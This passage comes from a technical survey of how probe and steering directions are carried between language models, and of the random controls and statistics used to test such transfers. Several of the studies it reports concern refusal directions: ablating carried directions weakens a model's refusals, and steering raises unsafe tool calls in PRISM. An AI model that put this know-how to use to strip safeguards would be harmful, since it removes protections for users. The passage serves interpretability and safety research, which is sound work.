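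The probe rule and the steering rule give the same result when the map is a rotation Q. The inverse of Q is its transpose, so the probe rule gives (Qᵀ)ᵀw = Qw, which is the steering rule. For example, a 90-degree counterclockwise rotation takes (1, 1) to (−1, 1) under both rules.

When one map is fitted each way between two real models, neither map is exactly the inverse of the other, and no exact inverse exists if the models' widths differ. Sadeghi and Becker fit both maps and report that a probe or steering direction transfers well only under the rule for its own type.

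### From word translation to the transfer papers of 2025

The maps are older than chat models. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* (Murphy and Brostow, 2026) traces them to machine translation, where Mikolov and colleagues linked the word vectors of two languages with a linear map and Xing and colleagues later restricted the map to a rotation. In 2023, Maiorca and colleagues used simple maps to reuse a component of one neural network inside another.

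Several groups applied the idea to steering language models in 2025. *Activation Space Interventions Can Be Transferred Between Large Language Models* (Oozeer, Nathawani and colleagues) and *Linear Representation Transferability Hypothesis* (Bello, Das and colleagues) carried steering vectors between models of different sizes and families. Between them, the two papers used linear maps and autoencoders, which can also learn nonlinear maps. *Cross-model Transferability Among Large Language Models on the Platonic Representations of Concepts* (Huang and colleagues) fitted linear maps on small sets of contrasting examples, as *Atlas-Alignment* (Puri, Berend and colleagues, 2025) describes.

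In *Transferring Linear Features Across Language Models with Model Stitching*, Chen, Merullo and colleagues moved probes, steering vectors and whole sparse autoencoders between models of different sizes in one family. They trained the forward and reverse maps together so that each would undo the other, and used the two rules above. But they tested probes and steering vectors on different pairs of models, so we can't tell from their results which of the two transfers better.

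### How much of the effect survives the move?

Sadeghi and Becker made that comparison with their Llama, Qwen and Gemma models. They fitted ridge maps on 12,800 pieces of neutral text for all six ordered pairs of models, then used the maps to carry probes and differences of means for truthfulness and sentiment from one model to another, giving 12 cases.

A carried probe kept 81 to 91 per cent of the native probe's accuracy above chance. The carried difference of means had 44 to 93 per cent of the native steering effect, a smaller share than the probe's in 11 of the 12 cases. Sadeghi and Becker also tested a direction for "unknown", which makes a model admit that it doesn't know an answer. Carried probes kept 89 to 96 per cent of their accuracy above chance. On questions where the model was wrong and unsure, carried steering directions increased these admissions by only 30 to 79 per cent as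 much as native ones did.

Part of the gap comes from the scale. Accuracy can't exceed 100 per cent, so two probes near the top can have similar accuracy even if one separates the classes much better. For example, if the native probe ranks pairs correctly 97 per cent of the time and the carried one 90 per cent, the carried probe keeps 85 per cent of the accuracy above chance. But if the scores in each class follow a bell curve, it keeps only 68 per cent of the distance between the classes. Measured by this distance, the carried probes in the study kept 65 to 79 per cent. That was still more than the steering directions kept in 9 of the 12 cases.

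The researchers decided in advance to count a share of at least 0.8 as strong and one below 0.5 as weak. By these rules, nine of the 12 cases were inconclusive, mostly because the steering share fell in between. The 12 cases are not independent, because they reuse the same three models.

Poor fit in the maps may explain some of the lost steering effect. Their R² was between 0.48 and 0.70 on held-out neutral text, but only 0.13 to 0.47 on the texts about truthfulness and sentiment, which are the kind that matter for the test. Fitting the maps on such texts might help, but the maps could then learn the concept from the examples, which would make a successful transfer less surprising.

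### Anchor coordinates

Kim and Han carry directions without fitting a map. Their method, introduced in the first section, describes a direction by its cosines with a model's activations on 300 shared prompts, the anchors. They average these lists over several source models:

c = (1/|S|) Σ Â_m r̂_m over the models m in S

Here each row of the matrix Â_m is model m's activation for one anchor, centered and then scaled to length one. The vector r̂_m is the model's native direction, also scaled to length one. Each entry of c measures how closely the direction points towards one anchor, averaged over the models.

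To project the direction back into a new model B, they add up B's own anchor activations, weighted by the entries of c:

v_B = Â_Bᵀc

If the source models' refusal directions point towards a prompt about weapons and away from one about arithmetic, v_B gives B's activation for the weapons prompt a positive weight and its activation for the arithmetic prompt a negative one. The researcher only has to run the anchors through the new model, so they need no labelled harmful and harmless requests for it.

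This projection does not exactly undo the first step. With a single source model A, the procedure multiplies the direction by Â_BᵀÂ_A, which is the matrix C from the Procrustes solution, computed on the anchors. The anchor method keeps the stretching in C, which Procrustes removes. Suppose eight of ten anchors lie along the first axis of a two-dimensional model and two along the second. Sending the direction (1, 1) through the anchors and back into the same model gives (8, 2), which has a cosine of 0.86 with the original. The result is also always a linear combination of the anchor activations, which span at most 299 of Mistral's 4,096 dimensions.

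The study covers ten behavioural contrasts in five model families. Directions for the same contrast had a mean cosine of 0.79 in anchor coordinates among Llama, Qwen, Mistral and Microsoft's Phi, but 0.19 between Gemma and these four. Gemma's cosines with the others were 0.62 or 0.63 for mathematics but slightly negative for factual questions and science.

However, the mean cosine of 0.79 is meaningful only to the extent that it exceeds the cosines between unrelated contrasts, which could also be fairly high because the anchors exaggerate some directions. A classification test gives some reassurance. Kim and Han trained a classifier on the anchor coordinates of prompts from four models, then used it to identify which of the ten contrasts a prompt from the fifth belonged to. Guessing would be right 10 per cent of the time. The classifier was right 83 per cent of the time on average when the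 fifth model was Llama, Qwen, Mistral or Phi, but only 16 per cent of the time when it was Gemma.

For the steering test, they averaged the directions of Llama, Qwen, Phi and Gemma, carried the average into Mistral and varied the dose from −5 to +5. The table shows the resulting changes. The first three rows are refusal rates on different sets of prompts. Sentiment is a score from 0 to 1, and emotion is the probability of anger minus the probability of joy.

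| Readout in Mistral | Carried | Native | Random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal, WildJailbreak | +0.22 | +0.31 | +0.03 |
| Refusal, JailbreakBench | +0.43 | +0.44 | +0.07 |
| Refusal, XSTest | +0.46 | +0.55 | +0.02 |
| Sentiment | +0.23 | +0.50 | +0.07 |
| Emotion | +0.53 | +1.17 | −0.12 |

The carried direction has 71 to 98 per cent of the native direction's effect on refusal, but less than half of its effect on sentiment and emotion. The largest shift in refusals, 0.46, comes mainly from the negative doses. Mistral's unsteered refusal rate on XSTest was 0.86. The carried direction lowered it to 0.54 at a dose of −5 and raised it to 1.00 at +5, while the native direction moved it to 0.39 and 0.94 at the same doses. So the carried direction was slightly better at adding refusals and worse at removing them. XSTest also supplied 20 of the 300 anchors, but none of the test prompts were among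 them.

These doses are so large that a random push of the same size lowered Mistral's accuracy on mathematics problems from 64 per cent to about 15 per cent. Random pushes had little effect on refusal, which still shows that the direction matters, but the evidence comes from a model that had lost much of its ability to reason.

### Comparing directions by the words they promote

Another approach defines directions from the start by their effect on the output. Murphy and Brostow do this with the Jacobian lens, which Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues introduced in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026).

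Suppose we change the residual stream at some layer by a small amount δ. The later layers turn this into a change of about Jδ at the end of the model, where J is the Jacobian, the matrix of sensitivities of the final activation to the earlier one. Murphy and Brostow add up these sensitivities over the current and later tokens and average over many texts. If u is the output vector of a word, the word's score changes by about

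u · (Jδ) = (Jᵀu) · δ

The vector v = Jᵀu is the direction at the earlier layer that raises the word's score fastest. For example, if J maps (1, 0) to (1, 3) and leaves (0, 1) unchanged, and the output vector for "yes" is (0, 1), then v = (3, 1). Only the second coordinate affects the score for "yes" at the output, but at the earlier layer the first coordinate affects it three times as much as the second.

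Doing this for every word gives a set of directions, which Murphy and Brostow call the model's J-space. They first compare two models without a map between them. They take 1,456 words that are single tokens in all the models, compute the cosine between every pair of word directions within each model, and compare the two tables of cosines. Their measure averages 0 for unrelated tables and is 1 for proportional ones.

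Across 23 base models from the Pythia, Qwen, OLMo, Llama and Gemma families, the average similarity between families rose from 0.50 at the first block to 0.78 at 87 per cent of the depth. Shuffling the words reduced the similarity to 0.002. The output vectors alone had a similarity of 0.64, since words with related meanings have similar output vectors in every model. When the researchers replaced the trained blocks with random ones but kept the output vectors, the similarity was 0.57, so training the blocks contributed about 0.21.

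Comparing cosines is closely related to fitting a Procrustes map, because two sets of vectors have the same pairwise dot products exactly when some rotation or reflection takes one set onto the other. Murphy and Brostow therefore fitted a Procrustes map on 6,000 words and used it to carry 300 other words from one model into another, for 56 ordered pairs of models from different families.

The test measures side effects. Pushing a model towards "dog", for example, should raise "puppy" more than "carburetor". For each carried word, the researchers ranked the effects on 2,499 other words and correlated that ranking with the one produced by the receiving model's own direction. With a rotation as the map, the correlation was 0.78 halfway through the models and 0.72 in late layers. Ridge, the best linear map, reached 0.85 and 0.78, so the rotation achieves 92 per cent of ridge's correlation. Most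 of the difference comes from stretching, because a map that rotates and also rescales each model's axes by their usual variation does nearly as well as ridge.

The 92 per cent is a ratio of two correlations, which ignore the size of the effects, so it is not a share of the native effect. The difference was clearest when Murphy and Brostow carried directions between language models and image classifiers that had never processed text. In those tests, the rotation had 84 to 85 per cent of the ridge map's effect but only 20 to 23 per cent of the native effect.

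In another test, the carried directions came much closer to matching the effect of the model's own directions. The researchers carried directions such as "elephant minus dog" from language models into Qwen3-VL, a model that answers questions about images, and added them to one half of a picture of two dogs. Across 24 pairs of objects, Qwen3-VL reported the new object only in that half in 92 per cent of tests, compared with 100 per cent using its own direction.

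These word directions are gradients, so they transform as probes do under a change of coordinates. But Murphy and Brostow use them for steering, and steering vectors transform by a different rule. With a general linear map, we would have to decide which rule applies. They avoid the problem by fitting the map between the two models' word directions rather than between their activations.

The study also shows that the two ways of comparing function can disagree. When each model was steered along its own direction for the same word, the side effects in the two models had a correlation of about 0.45, compared with 0.72 to 0.78 for carried directions. A carried direction and a native one both act through the receiving model's later layers, which tend to produce similar side effects from similar pushes. A good transfer therefore doesn't guarantee that the functional signatures match. Because J-space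 contains a direction for each word, the results don't directly cover a behaviour like refusal, which a model can express in many words.

### Borrowing labelled directions

Puri and colleagues start from a library of directions instead of a single one. Their "Concept Atlas" is a sparse autoencoder for Gemma 2 2B with about 16,000 latents, each with a short description such as "chess-related terminology". They fit a map between these latents and the activations of another model, using 500,000 text sequences and no labelled examples of the concepts. Since tokenizers differ, they keep only the highest value that each latent and each activation coordinate reaches in a sequence, so they don't need to match individual tokens.

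To steer another model towards London, say, they select the atlas latents about London, map them into that model and add the result to its activations. They then rescale the activations to their original length. A language model judges whether the text is about the concept, and the score is

f = 100 × (r − r₀) / (1 − r₀)

where r₀ is the share of texts about the concept without steering and r is the share with it, at the strength that works best. An increase from 10 to 55 per cent, for example, gives a score of 50. The table shows averages over ten concepts. "Covariance" means that the researchers used a matrix like C directly as the map.

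| Steered model | Random direction | Regression | Covariance | Procrustes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 1.4 | 2.8 | 5.1 | 24.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 1.6 | 2.5 | 3.8 | 24.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, layer 12 | 5.0 | 6.9 | 39.8 | 37.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, layer 19 | 3.1 | 5.2 | 19.8 | 42.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, five layers at once | 1.6 | 7.2 | 36.1 | 85.1 |

Procrustes does best everywhere except at layer 12 of Llama, where the covariance map does slightly better. Dropping the stretching might also improve the anchor method, since it resembles the covariance map.

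The poor result for regression in Atlas-Alignment may come from how the map was fitted rather than from a limit of linear maps in general, so it may not contradict Murphy and Brostow, whose ridge map beat the rotation. Unlike ridge regression, the regression in Atlas-Alignment has no penalty on large weights. One test scored how well the map found the right Llama feature for a concept, with 1 meaning that it always ranked the right feature first. As the data grew from 10,000 to 500,000 sequences, regression fell from 0.85 to 0.03, while Procrustes improved from 0.85 to 0.97.

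A score of 85 means that the carried direction achieved 85 per cent of the possible increase over unsteered text. It doesn't tell us how much of the native effect survives. To find that, we would have to steer the same model with its own direction for the concept and score both in the same way. The score also uses the best of ten steering strengths and doesn't penalise incoherent text.

The atlas results help explain Gemma's low similarity in anchor coordinates. Kim and Han found that Gemma 2 2B also differed from the other families, yet its latents can steer Llama and Qwen. Murphy and Brostow's results for the newer Gemma 3 are consistent with this, with late-layer similarities of 0.66 to 0.71 against an overall average of 0.78. Gemma's activation space probably corresponds to those of the other families to a useful degree, and the anchor method misses much of that correspondence. None of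 these transfers involved refusal, so Gemma's refusal direction could still be an exception.

### When the carried direction does more than the native one

Bonás, Almeida and colleagues (2026), in *PRISM*, found that a direction carried in from another model can have a stronger effect than the native direction, though we might expect it to lose some of its effect in the transfer. They studied models that can call tools, such as a function that filters job applicants, and counted how often a model proposed a call that would carry out a harmful request. A model can refuse in words and still propose such a call.

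They carried directions from a smaller to a larger model within the Qwen, Ministral and Llama lines. In the smaller model, they sampled four responses to each request and computed the share that were unsafe. The direction is the average of the requests' activations, each weighted by its unsafe share minus the mean share. If the mean is 0.25, a request with two unsafe responses out of four gets a weight of +0.25, and one with none gets −0.25. They fitted the map from the smaller model's activations to the larger model's on harmless tool requests only. It reduces the smaller model's activations to the 256 directions along which they vary most, predicts the corresponding values in the larger model by ridge regression, and converts these back into full activations.

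The table shows the change in the rate of unsafe calls, in percentage points. The additions used a system prompt with an instruction to refuse unethical requests, and the subtractions used one without that instruction.

| Models | Carried, added | Native, added | Carried, subtracted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5, 9B to 27B | +76.01 | +0.88 | no dose selected |
| Ministral 3, 8B to 14B | +3.62 | +7.38 | −7.65 |
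| Llama 3.1, 8B to 70B | +27.50 | +76.82 | −35.15 |

The carried direction has 49 per cent of the native effect in Ministral and 36 per cent in Llama. In Qwen, it has 86 times the native effect, which mainly shows that the ratio is uninformative when the native direction has almost no effect. Large Qwen rarely makes unsafe calls. In the data used to choose a layer, only four of its responses were unsafe, and all four came from one group of related requests. With so few examples, a native direction is hard to estimate and a direction from another model may well be better, so "native" means only that the direction comes from the same model.

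Unequal doses also complicate the comparison. Bonás and colleagues chose the dose separately for each direction, and in the large Llama model they used a strength of 4 for the carried direction and 8 for the native one. The gap might be smaller at equal doses.

A more serious problem with the Llama result is that the increase may have little to do with what the safety labels measured. A direction computed after shuffling those labels raised the rate by 46.50 points in the large Llama, more than the carried direction did, while random directions changed it by at most 1.63 points in any of the larger models. The size of the effects also depends on the judge. When the researchers rechecked the large Llama's responses, two AI judges disagreed on 59 per cent of 952 possible violations, and subtracting the direction reduced the rate by 12 to 39 points, depending on which judge they used.

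## How do random transports show that a match is more than chance?

A direction carried from one model to another can change the second model's behaviour even if the two models have nothing in common. The added vector may be large, or the map may turn almost any vector into one that produces the behaviour. Researchers can test these explanations with random transports, which break the correspondence between the models and keep the rest of the procedure the same. A random transport passes either the true direction through a random or shuffled map, or a random direction through the fitted map.

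### What each control rules out

| Control | Explanation it tests |
|---|---|
| A random direction of the same length | Any push this long would do |
| A random direction that disturbs the output equally | Any equally disruptive push would do |
| The true direction through a random rotation | Any map would do |
| The true direction through a map fitted on shuffled pairs | The fitting procedure creates the effect |
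| A random source direction through the fitted map | The map pushes everything towards the behaviour |
| Another concept's direction through the fitted map | The match is not specific to the concept |
| The same comparison in untrained models | The architecture alone creates the match |

Equal length is easy to arrange, but two pushes of the same length can disturb a model very differently. We can measure the disturbance with the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the next-token probabilities without the push (P) and with it (P′), on unrelated text:

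KL(P, P′) = Σ Pᵢ ln(Pᵢ / P′ᵢ)

Suppose the carried direction gives a divergence of 0.20 and a random one of the same length gives 0.02. The divergence is zero without a push and can't be negative, so for small pushes it grows with the square of the length. The random direction therefore has to be about √10, or 3.2, times as long to disturb the output as much.

The problem is worse for ablation. In 4,096 dimensions, a random direction typically has a cosine of about 1/64 with an activation, so ablating it removes a component only 1.6 per cent as long as the activation. Ablating a refusal direction with a cosine of, say, 0.3 with the same activation removes a component 19 times as long. A random ablation that changes nothing is therefore weak evidence that the refusal direction is special.

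A completely random rotation turns any fixed vector into a completely random direction, so for a single direction this control is the same as using a random direction of equal length. The two controls differ only when we carry several directions together, because the rotation keeps the angles between them.

The difficulty of the test also depends on how researchers draw the random directions. A vector of random numbers lies mostly outside the small region that a model's activations fill. A direction computed after shuffling the prompts' labels is still a difference between averages of real activations, so it makes a harder test. In the large Llama model that Bonás and colleagues steered, random directions had almost no effect, while a shuffled-label direction had a larger effect than the carried direction.

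### How many random transports are enough?

If we run n random transports and b of them have at least as large an effect as the real one, the p-value is

p = (1 + b) / (1 + n)

If none of 199 random transports has an effect as large as the real one's, p = 1/200 = 0.005. This is because, if the real transport were no different from the random ones, each of the 200 would have a 1/200 chance of having the largest effect. With only 19 random transports, p can't fall below 1/20 = 0.05, however large the real effect is.

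We can test whether a match is specific to its concept by comparing several concepts at once. Suppose we have measured the signatures of ten directions in Llama and of the corresponding ten in Qwen, and we match them one to one by similarity without looking at their names. If the matching were random, each direction would have a 1 in 10 chance of getting the right partner, so we would expect one correct pair on average. The probability of getting all ten right would be 1/10!, or 1 in 3,628,800. Fewer correct pairs can still be evidence of a real match, since at least three would occur by chance 8 per cent of the time, and at least four 1.9 per cent of the time.

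This calculation treats all ten concepts as equally easy to confuse. If five concern safety and five concern reasoning, signatures that only distinguish the two groups would give two correct pairs on average. In that case, shuffling only within the groups is better. The probability of getting all ten pairs right by chance is then 1/(5! × 5!), or 1 in 14,400.

### Fitting a map on the wrong pairs

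Bosco and Srinivasan (2026), in *Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention*, used shuffled pairs to test a map from Llama-3.1-8B to Falcon-Mamba-7B, a state-space model that passes information along the text in a running state instead of using attention. They ran the same harmful and harmless prompts through both models, fitted a Procrustes rotation and used it to transfer a probe for harm from Llama to Falcon-Mamba. The transferred probe ranked harmful prompts above harmless ones almost 100 per cent of the time, but only 33 per cent of the time when they fitted the rotation on activations from mismatched prompts. They call the mismatched version a random rotation, but it is a better control than an arbitrary rotation because it comes from the same fitting procedure.

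Guessing would give 50 per cent, but a shuffled map can do worse. Suppose both models represent two harmful prompts as (1, 0.1) and (1, −0.1) and two harmless ones as (−1, 0.1) and (−1, −0.1). With the right pairs, the matrix C = Σ yᵢxᵢᵀ from which we compute the rotation is diag(4, 0.04), and the best map changes nothing. If we instead pair each harmful prompt with a harmless one, the first entry becomes −4 and the map reverses the first axis, so the carried probe scores harmless prompts higher than harmful ones. A random shuffle can partly do the same if it pairs slightly more than half of the harmful prompts with harmless ones.

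The control does not show whether the map depends on the exact prompt pairs or only on which prompts are harmful. In the same example, if we swap the two harmful prompts with each other and the two harmless ones with each other, every pair is wrong, but C is diag(4, −0.04). The map reverses the second axis and still carries the harm axis perfectly, so the harm labels alone are enough to align that axis. Since the probe fell to 33 per cent, Bosco and Srinivasan's shuffle must have mixed the two sets. A stricter control would shuffle the prompts only within each set. If the probe still worked, we would know only that both models separate harmful from harmless prompts, which is a much weaker finding than a shared representation.

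They also tested the probe on categories of prompts left out of the fit. On the hardest category, discrimination, Falcon-Mamba's native probe ranked the prompts correctly 78 per cent of the time and the carried one 75 per cent. The probe carried from Llama and from Mistral beat the shuffled version in all 16 tests. Because the tests share models and most of their training prompts, the probability of 16 fair coins all landing heads, 1 in 65,536, isn't a valid p-value here.

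Bosco and Srinivasan seem wrong to argue that a map that merely matched Falcon-Mamba's own harm axis would not reproduce which categories are hard. Such a map would make the carried probe a copy of the native one, so both would do poorly on the same categories.

### A map that favours one direction

A general linear map can turn random directions into useful ones. Suppose the map stretches the first axis by a factor of five and leaves the second unchanged, and refusal lies along the first axis. The map takes the direction (0.6, 0.8) to (3, 0.8), which raises its cosine with the refusal axis from 0.6 to 0.97. A map fitted on harmful and harmless prompts is likely to have this bias, because most of the variation it must reproduce lies along the axis between them.

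Bosco and Srinivasan found that random source directions, after passing through their ridge maps, could have a cosine of up to 0.515 with the target model's own refusal direction. They therefore removed the component along that refusal direction from each mapped random direction. The corrected control shows whether other directions would work equally well, but it can no longer show whether the map turns every direction towards refusal, because they removed that component from the random directions and left it in the mapped direction being tested.

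The correction matters in at least one case, from Falcon-Mamba to Mistral, where the uncorrected control had made the effect of the carried direction look unspecific. Researchers should report results with both the corrected and uncorrected controls. They can also carry directions with a rotation, which preserves angles and so can't pull random directions towards one axis. With a suitably fitted rotation, ablating the refusal directions carried from Llama and Mistral weakened Falcon-Mamba's refusals about as much as ablating its native direction, and far more than the corrected random control did.

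### Random directions across a hundred pairs

The largest test with these controls covers 11 chat models from the Llama, Qwen, Gemma, Phi and Mistral families, with 1 to 72 billion parameters. In *Interpretability Is Not Model-Specific*, Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues (2026) fitted ridge maps between the models and carried refusal directions across 100 ordered pairs. Mistral-7B served only as a source, since it rarely refuses harmful requests. The table shows the effects as average percentages of the native effect. The effect of addition is measured by the increase in refusals of harmless prompts, and that of ablation by the drop in refusals of harmful ones.

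| Direction | Addition | Ablation |
|---|---|---|
| Carried, map fitted on ordinary questions | 54 | 71 |
| Carried, harmful and harmless prompts added to the fit | 102 | 82 |
| Carried, map fitted on mathematics problems only | 2 | 4 |
| Random source direction, map fitted on ordinary questions | 0 | 2 |
| Random direction in the target model | 1 | −1 |

Random directions recovered at most 1 per cent of the effect of addition and at most 4 per cent of the effect of ablation. Mapped random directions reached the ablation maximum when Armstrong and colleagues included one more target model. A badly chosen dose doesn't explain the weak results under addition, because mapped random directions never raised the refusal rate on harmless prompts above 4 per cent at any dose, while native directions raised it from 2 to as much as 88 per cent.

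The same controls worked for reading as well as steering. A sentiment probe carried through the map for ordinary questions was right 82 per cent of the time, while a mapped random direction was right 48 per cent, close to the 50 per cent expected from guessing. The maps also depended on correct pairing. Halfway through the models, maps fitted on 600 prompts had an average R² of 0.27 on new prompts, compared with −1.44 when the pairs were shuffled.

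The mathematics map shows that fitting on true pairs isn't sufficient. Mathematics problems hardly vary along the refusal direction, so the regression can't determine where that direction should map, and the regression's penalty shrinks the mapped direction towards zero. Armstrong and colleagues use the source model to calculate how much of a direction the fitting texts cover, on a scale from 0 to 1. Refusal directions with coverage of at least 0.95 recovered 99 per cent of the native effect on average, compared with 4 per cent for those below 0.8. A transfer may therefore fail because the fitting texts were unsuitable rather than because the models differ.

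Coverage also makes the random control easier to beat than it looks. The texts vary in few dimensions, so they probably cover a random source direction poorly, and the map preserves little of it. A direction for politeness or sentiment would be harder to beat if the same texts covered it well.

Armstrong and colleagues sent random source directions only through the map fitted on ordinary questions, so they have a control for the 54 per cent result but not for the 102 per cent result. The map behind the higher figure was also fitted on harmful and harmless prompts, which could make it favour the refusal axis, as happened with Bosco and Srinivasan's maps. This alone is unlikely to account for the higher figure, but the 54 per cent result is better evidence that the models correspond, because its map was fitted on texts that had nothing to do with refusal.

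The 100 pairs also reuse the same 11 models, so they are not independent experiments. When Armstrong and colleagues resampled pairs to estimate the uncertainty, the 95 per cent interval around the 54 per cent was 47 to 59. Resampling models gave a more realistic interval of 37 to 70.

These random directions had far less effect than Syed's, which had at least half the effect of the borrowed directions in every pair with a substantial change. The readouts may explain much of the difference. A model almost never refuses a harmless request by accident, so a random push is unlikely to produce refusals. Syed instead counted how often code disappeared from the answers, which many kinds of damage could cause.

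### Breaking the transport between Llama and Qwen

Yu, Xing and colleagues (2026) broke a single transport in several ways in *The Attribution Blind Spot*. They studied what a model does when a document contradicts the model's memory, for example when the model remembers Paris as the answer but the document gives Rome. They found a direction that shifts the model's preference between the two answers, carried it between Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B with a Procrustes map, and measured how much it changed the difference between the answers' log-scores.

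| Transport | Llama to Qwen | Qwen to Llama |
|---|---|---|
| Fitted map | 0.326 | 0.342 |
| Random map | 0.012 | 0.009 |
| Fitted map, wrong layer | −0.005 | −0.003 |
| Orthogonal direction | 0.008 | 0.007 |

The fitted map preserved 83 to 85 per cent of the native effect, while the intervals for all the controls included zero. The random map tests whether any map would produce the effect, the orthogonal direction tests whether any other direction would produce it, and the wrong layer tests whether the location matters.

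Even the fitted map was partly arbitrary, because Yu and colleagues fitted it on 500 prompts, which can determine the rotation in at most 499 of Qwen's 3,584 dimensions. But at least 98.4 per cent of the direction's squared length lay in the part the data determined, so the arbitrary part had little effect on the carried vector.

Yu and colleagues calculated the fitted map's p-value of 0.0008 by randomly reversing the signs of the effects for groups of questions. This tests whether the average effect on such questions is zero, but it doesn't compare the fitted map with random ones. To find out how often a random map would do as well, we would need to try many random maps and count how many do as well, as in the example with 199.

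The reported uncertainties are also more alike than bootstrap intervals usually are. All six control intervals extend exactly 0.047 to either side of the estimate. In related tests within single models, the intervals for 87 and for 777 questions both extend 0.048 to either side, although we would expect a wider interval with fewer questions. The result is therefore weak evidence until another group reproduces it.

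### When random directions do just as well

A study within single models shows how misleading steering can be without a random control. Kwon (2026), in *They Infer What You Meant*, looked at people who share something they have made and want either recognition or criticism. Qwen2.5-3B often offers feedback to people who only want recognition. Kwon steered the model towards each intent and counted how many of 24 messages received feedback. The model gave feedback on 17 when steered towards "evaluate" and 3 when steered towards "recognize", a difference of 14. In Qwen2.5-7B, the difference was 16.

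None of 48 random directions of the same length had as large an effect in either model, so p = 1/49, or about 0.02, the lowest value possible with that many directions. But the strongest random directions reached differences of 13 in the smaller model and 15 in the larger one, each one reply short of the real effect, and this closeness cannot be seen from the p-value alone. Most random directions had much smaller effects, so the result is probably not an accident.

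Kwon then tested another intent, whether someone describing a difficulty wants support or practical help. A probe read the intent from the activations with 71 to 86 per cent accuracy, compared with 57 per cent for a classifier that only counted words. Steering towards support also made the models respect that wish more often, but some random directions had a larger effect. The difference in replies was 6 in Qwen2.5-3B and 11 in Phi-3.5-mini, while the strongest random directions reached 19 and 16. The p-values were 0.31 and 0.14.

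If a direction that really controls the behaviour always had an effect of at least 6 in Qwen, observing that effect would favour a real control direction over a random one by only about 3 to 1 (1/0.31), because about 31 per cent of random directions would have one too. For recognition and criticism, the same calculation gives up to 49 to 1. The probe result still suggests that the model represents the wish for support, but the steering result adds very little evidence, and Kwon reports it as a null result.

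Kwon also carried the recognition direction from Qwen2.5-3B into Llama-3.1-8B, where it changed behaviour. But the map predicted new activations poorly, and Kwon calls the transfer result only suggestive.

### Models that have learned nothing

*Architecture-Dependent Causal Transfer of Activation States Across Large Language Models* (Cárdenas Piepereit, 2026) compared how Qwen2-0.5B and the encoder of Google's FLAN-T5-base represent a small set of words. The comparison included untrained copies of both models, with random weights. The table gives three measures of similarity for the middle layers. CKA (centered kernel alignment) subtracts the average activation, then compares the two models' tables of dot products between words.

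| Measure | Untrained | Trained |
|---|---|---|
| CKA | 0.81–0.82 | 0.013–0.015 |
| Procrustes | 0.95 | 0.11–0.12 |
| Overlap of nearest neighbours | 0.05–0.06 | 0.18–0.30 |

The models scored as far more similar on CKA and Procrustes before training than after. The overlap of nearest neighbours gives the opposite result, which is more plausible. Cárdenas Piepereit suggests that a few coordinates with very large values dominate CKA and Procrustes in trained models, which could explain the low scores after training.

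The untrained models may score high simply because random weights tend to give different words nearly perpendicular vectors. Suppose one model represents "cat", "dog" and "law" as (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1), and another as (0, 1, 0), (0, 0, 1) and (1, 0, 0). A rotation takes one set exactly onto the other, and CKA is 1 because any two different words have a dot product of 0 in both models. But the score is still 1 if we shuffle the words in one model, so it means only that each word is equally different from all the others. The vectors in the study could easily be nearly perpendicular, because it compared at most 48 words in spaces with hundreds of dimensions.

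A shuffled control would detect the problem. Armstrong and colleagues found an average CKA of 0.84 between trained models at mid-depth, almost the same as for these untrained ones. When they shuffled the prompts, the average dropped to 0.01, so their score depends on matching the right texts. The untrained control is still needed, because two untrained models might agree on real texts simply because sentences with the same tokens get similar vectors in each model.

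Steering needs a different version of this control because an untrained model doesn't refuse anything, so it has no refusal effect to compare. One option is to randomise only part of the model. Murphy and Brostow did this while keeping the trained output vectors, and found that much of the similarity between word directions remained.

### Correcting for the search

Researchers usually test more than one layer, dose or concept. With 32 layers, seven doses and ten concepts, there are 2,240 tests. If the models had nothing in common, about 112 of these would still have a p-value below 0.05. The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which multiplies each p-value by the number of tests. With 199 random transports, the lowest possible p-value is 0.005, so no result can stay at or below 0.05 after correcting for more than ten tests. With 2,240 tests, we would need about 44,800 random transports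 for any result to meet that threshold.

Holm's method is slightly less strict. It multiplies the smallest p-value by the number of tests, the next smallest by one fewer, and so on, never letting a corrected value fall below the one before it. Yu and colleagues tested the fitted map and its three controls, so they multiplied 2/10,001 by four to get their p-value of 0.0008. The Benjamini-Hochberg method instead limits the expected share of false positives among the significant results, which suits broad searches where some errors are acceptable.

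Cárdenas Piepereit used this last method in an experiment with only three tests, one for each pair of models. In one test, a small trained network turned Qwen2-0.5B's activation for a question into an activation for Phi-3-mini, which was inserted while Phi-3 generated text. In 7 of 30 attempts, the text was closer to the right question than to any of 19 others. This never happened when the inserted activation came from a wrong question. If both kinds of insertion were equally likely to succeed, the probability that all seven successes came from the same kind would be 2 × (1/2)⁷, or 0.016. Multiplying by three to correct for the three tests gives 0.047, just below the usual significance threshold of 0.05.

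However, the 30 attempts consist of ten questions with three random seeds each, so they are not independent. The seven successes could come from as few as three questions, and counting each question once would then give a p-value of 2 × (1/2)³, or 0.25.

The other two pairs, both with Mistral-7B as the target, showed no effect, although their maps had passed a random-map control. Given the activations, these maps identified the right question out of 20 in 45 to 50 per cent of cases, compared with 5 to 15 per cent for networks with random weights. A map can therefore beat random maps at matching activations and still fail to change behaviour.

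We can repeat the whole search for every random transport instead of correcting p-values afterwards. Suppose that a carried direction works best at layer 14, where it raises the refusal rate by 0.30, and that none of 199 random transports does as well at that layer. This gives a p-value of 0.005, but we chose the layer to suit only the carried direction. If we also choose the best layer for each random transport, and 18 of them then reach 0.30, the p-value is 19/200, or 0.095. This method also accounts for the similarity between neighbouring layers, which a Bonferroni correction does not.

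Kwon tested the random directions only at layers where the learned direction was known to work. The strongest random directions fell only one reply short, so searching over layers for each of them could well have produced a tie or better. Armstrong and colleagues avoided giving the carried direction this advantage. They chose the depth before any transfer, changed it only for one model whose native direction didn't work at that depth, and set every dose using the native direction alone.

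## Why must a match hold across layers and token positions?

Llama-3.1-8B has 32 layers and Qwen2.5-7B has 28, so a researcher comparing directions in the two models can choose among 896 pairs of layers. Trying four token positions for each pair, such as the last token of the prompt or the first token of the answer, gives 3,584 combinations. Some of these will look like a match by chance, even if the models have nothing in common. A chance match usually disappears at a neighbouring layer or on new prompts, while a real one should mostly survive.

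### The best of 896 pairings

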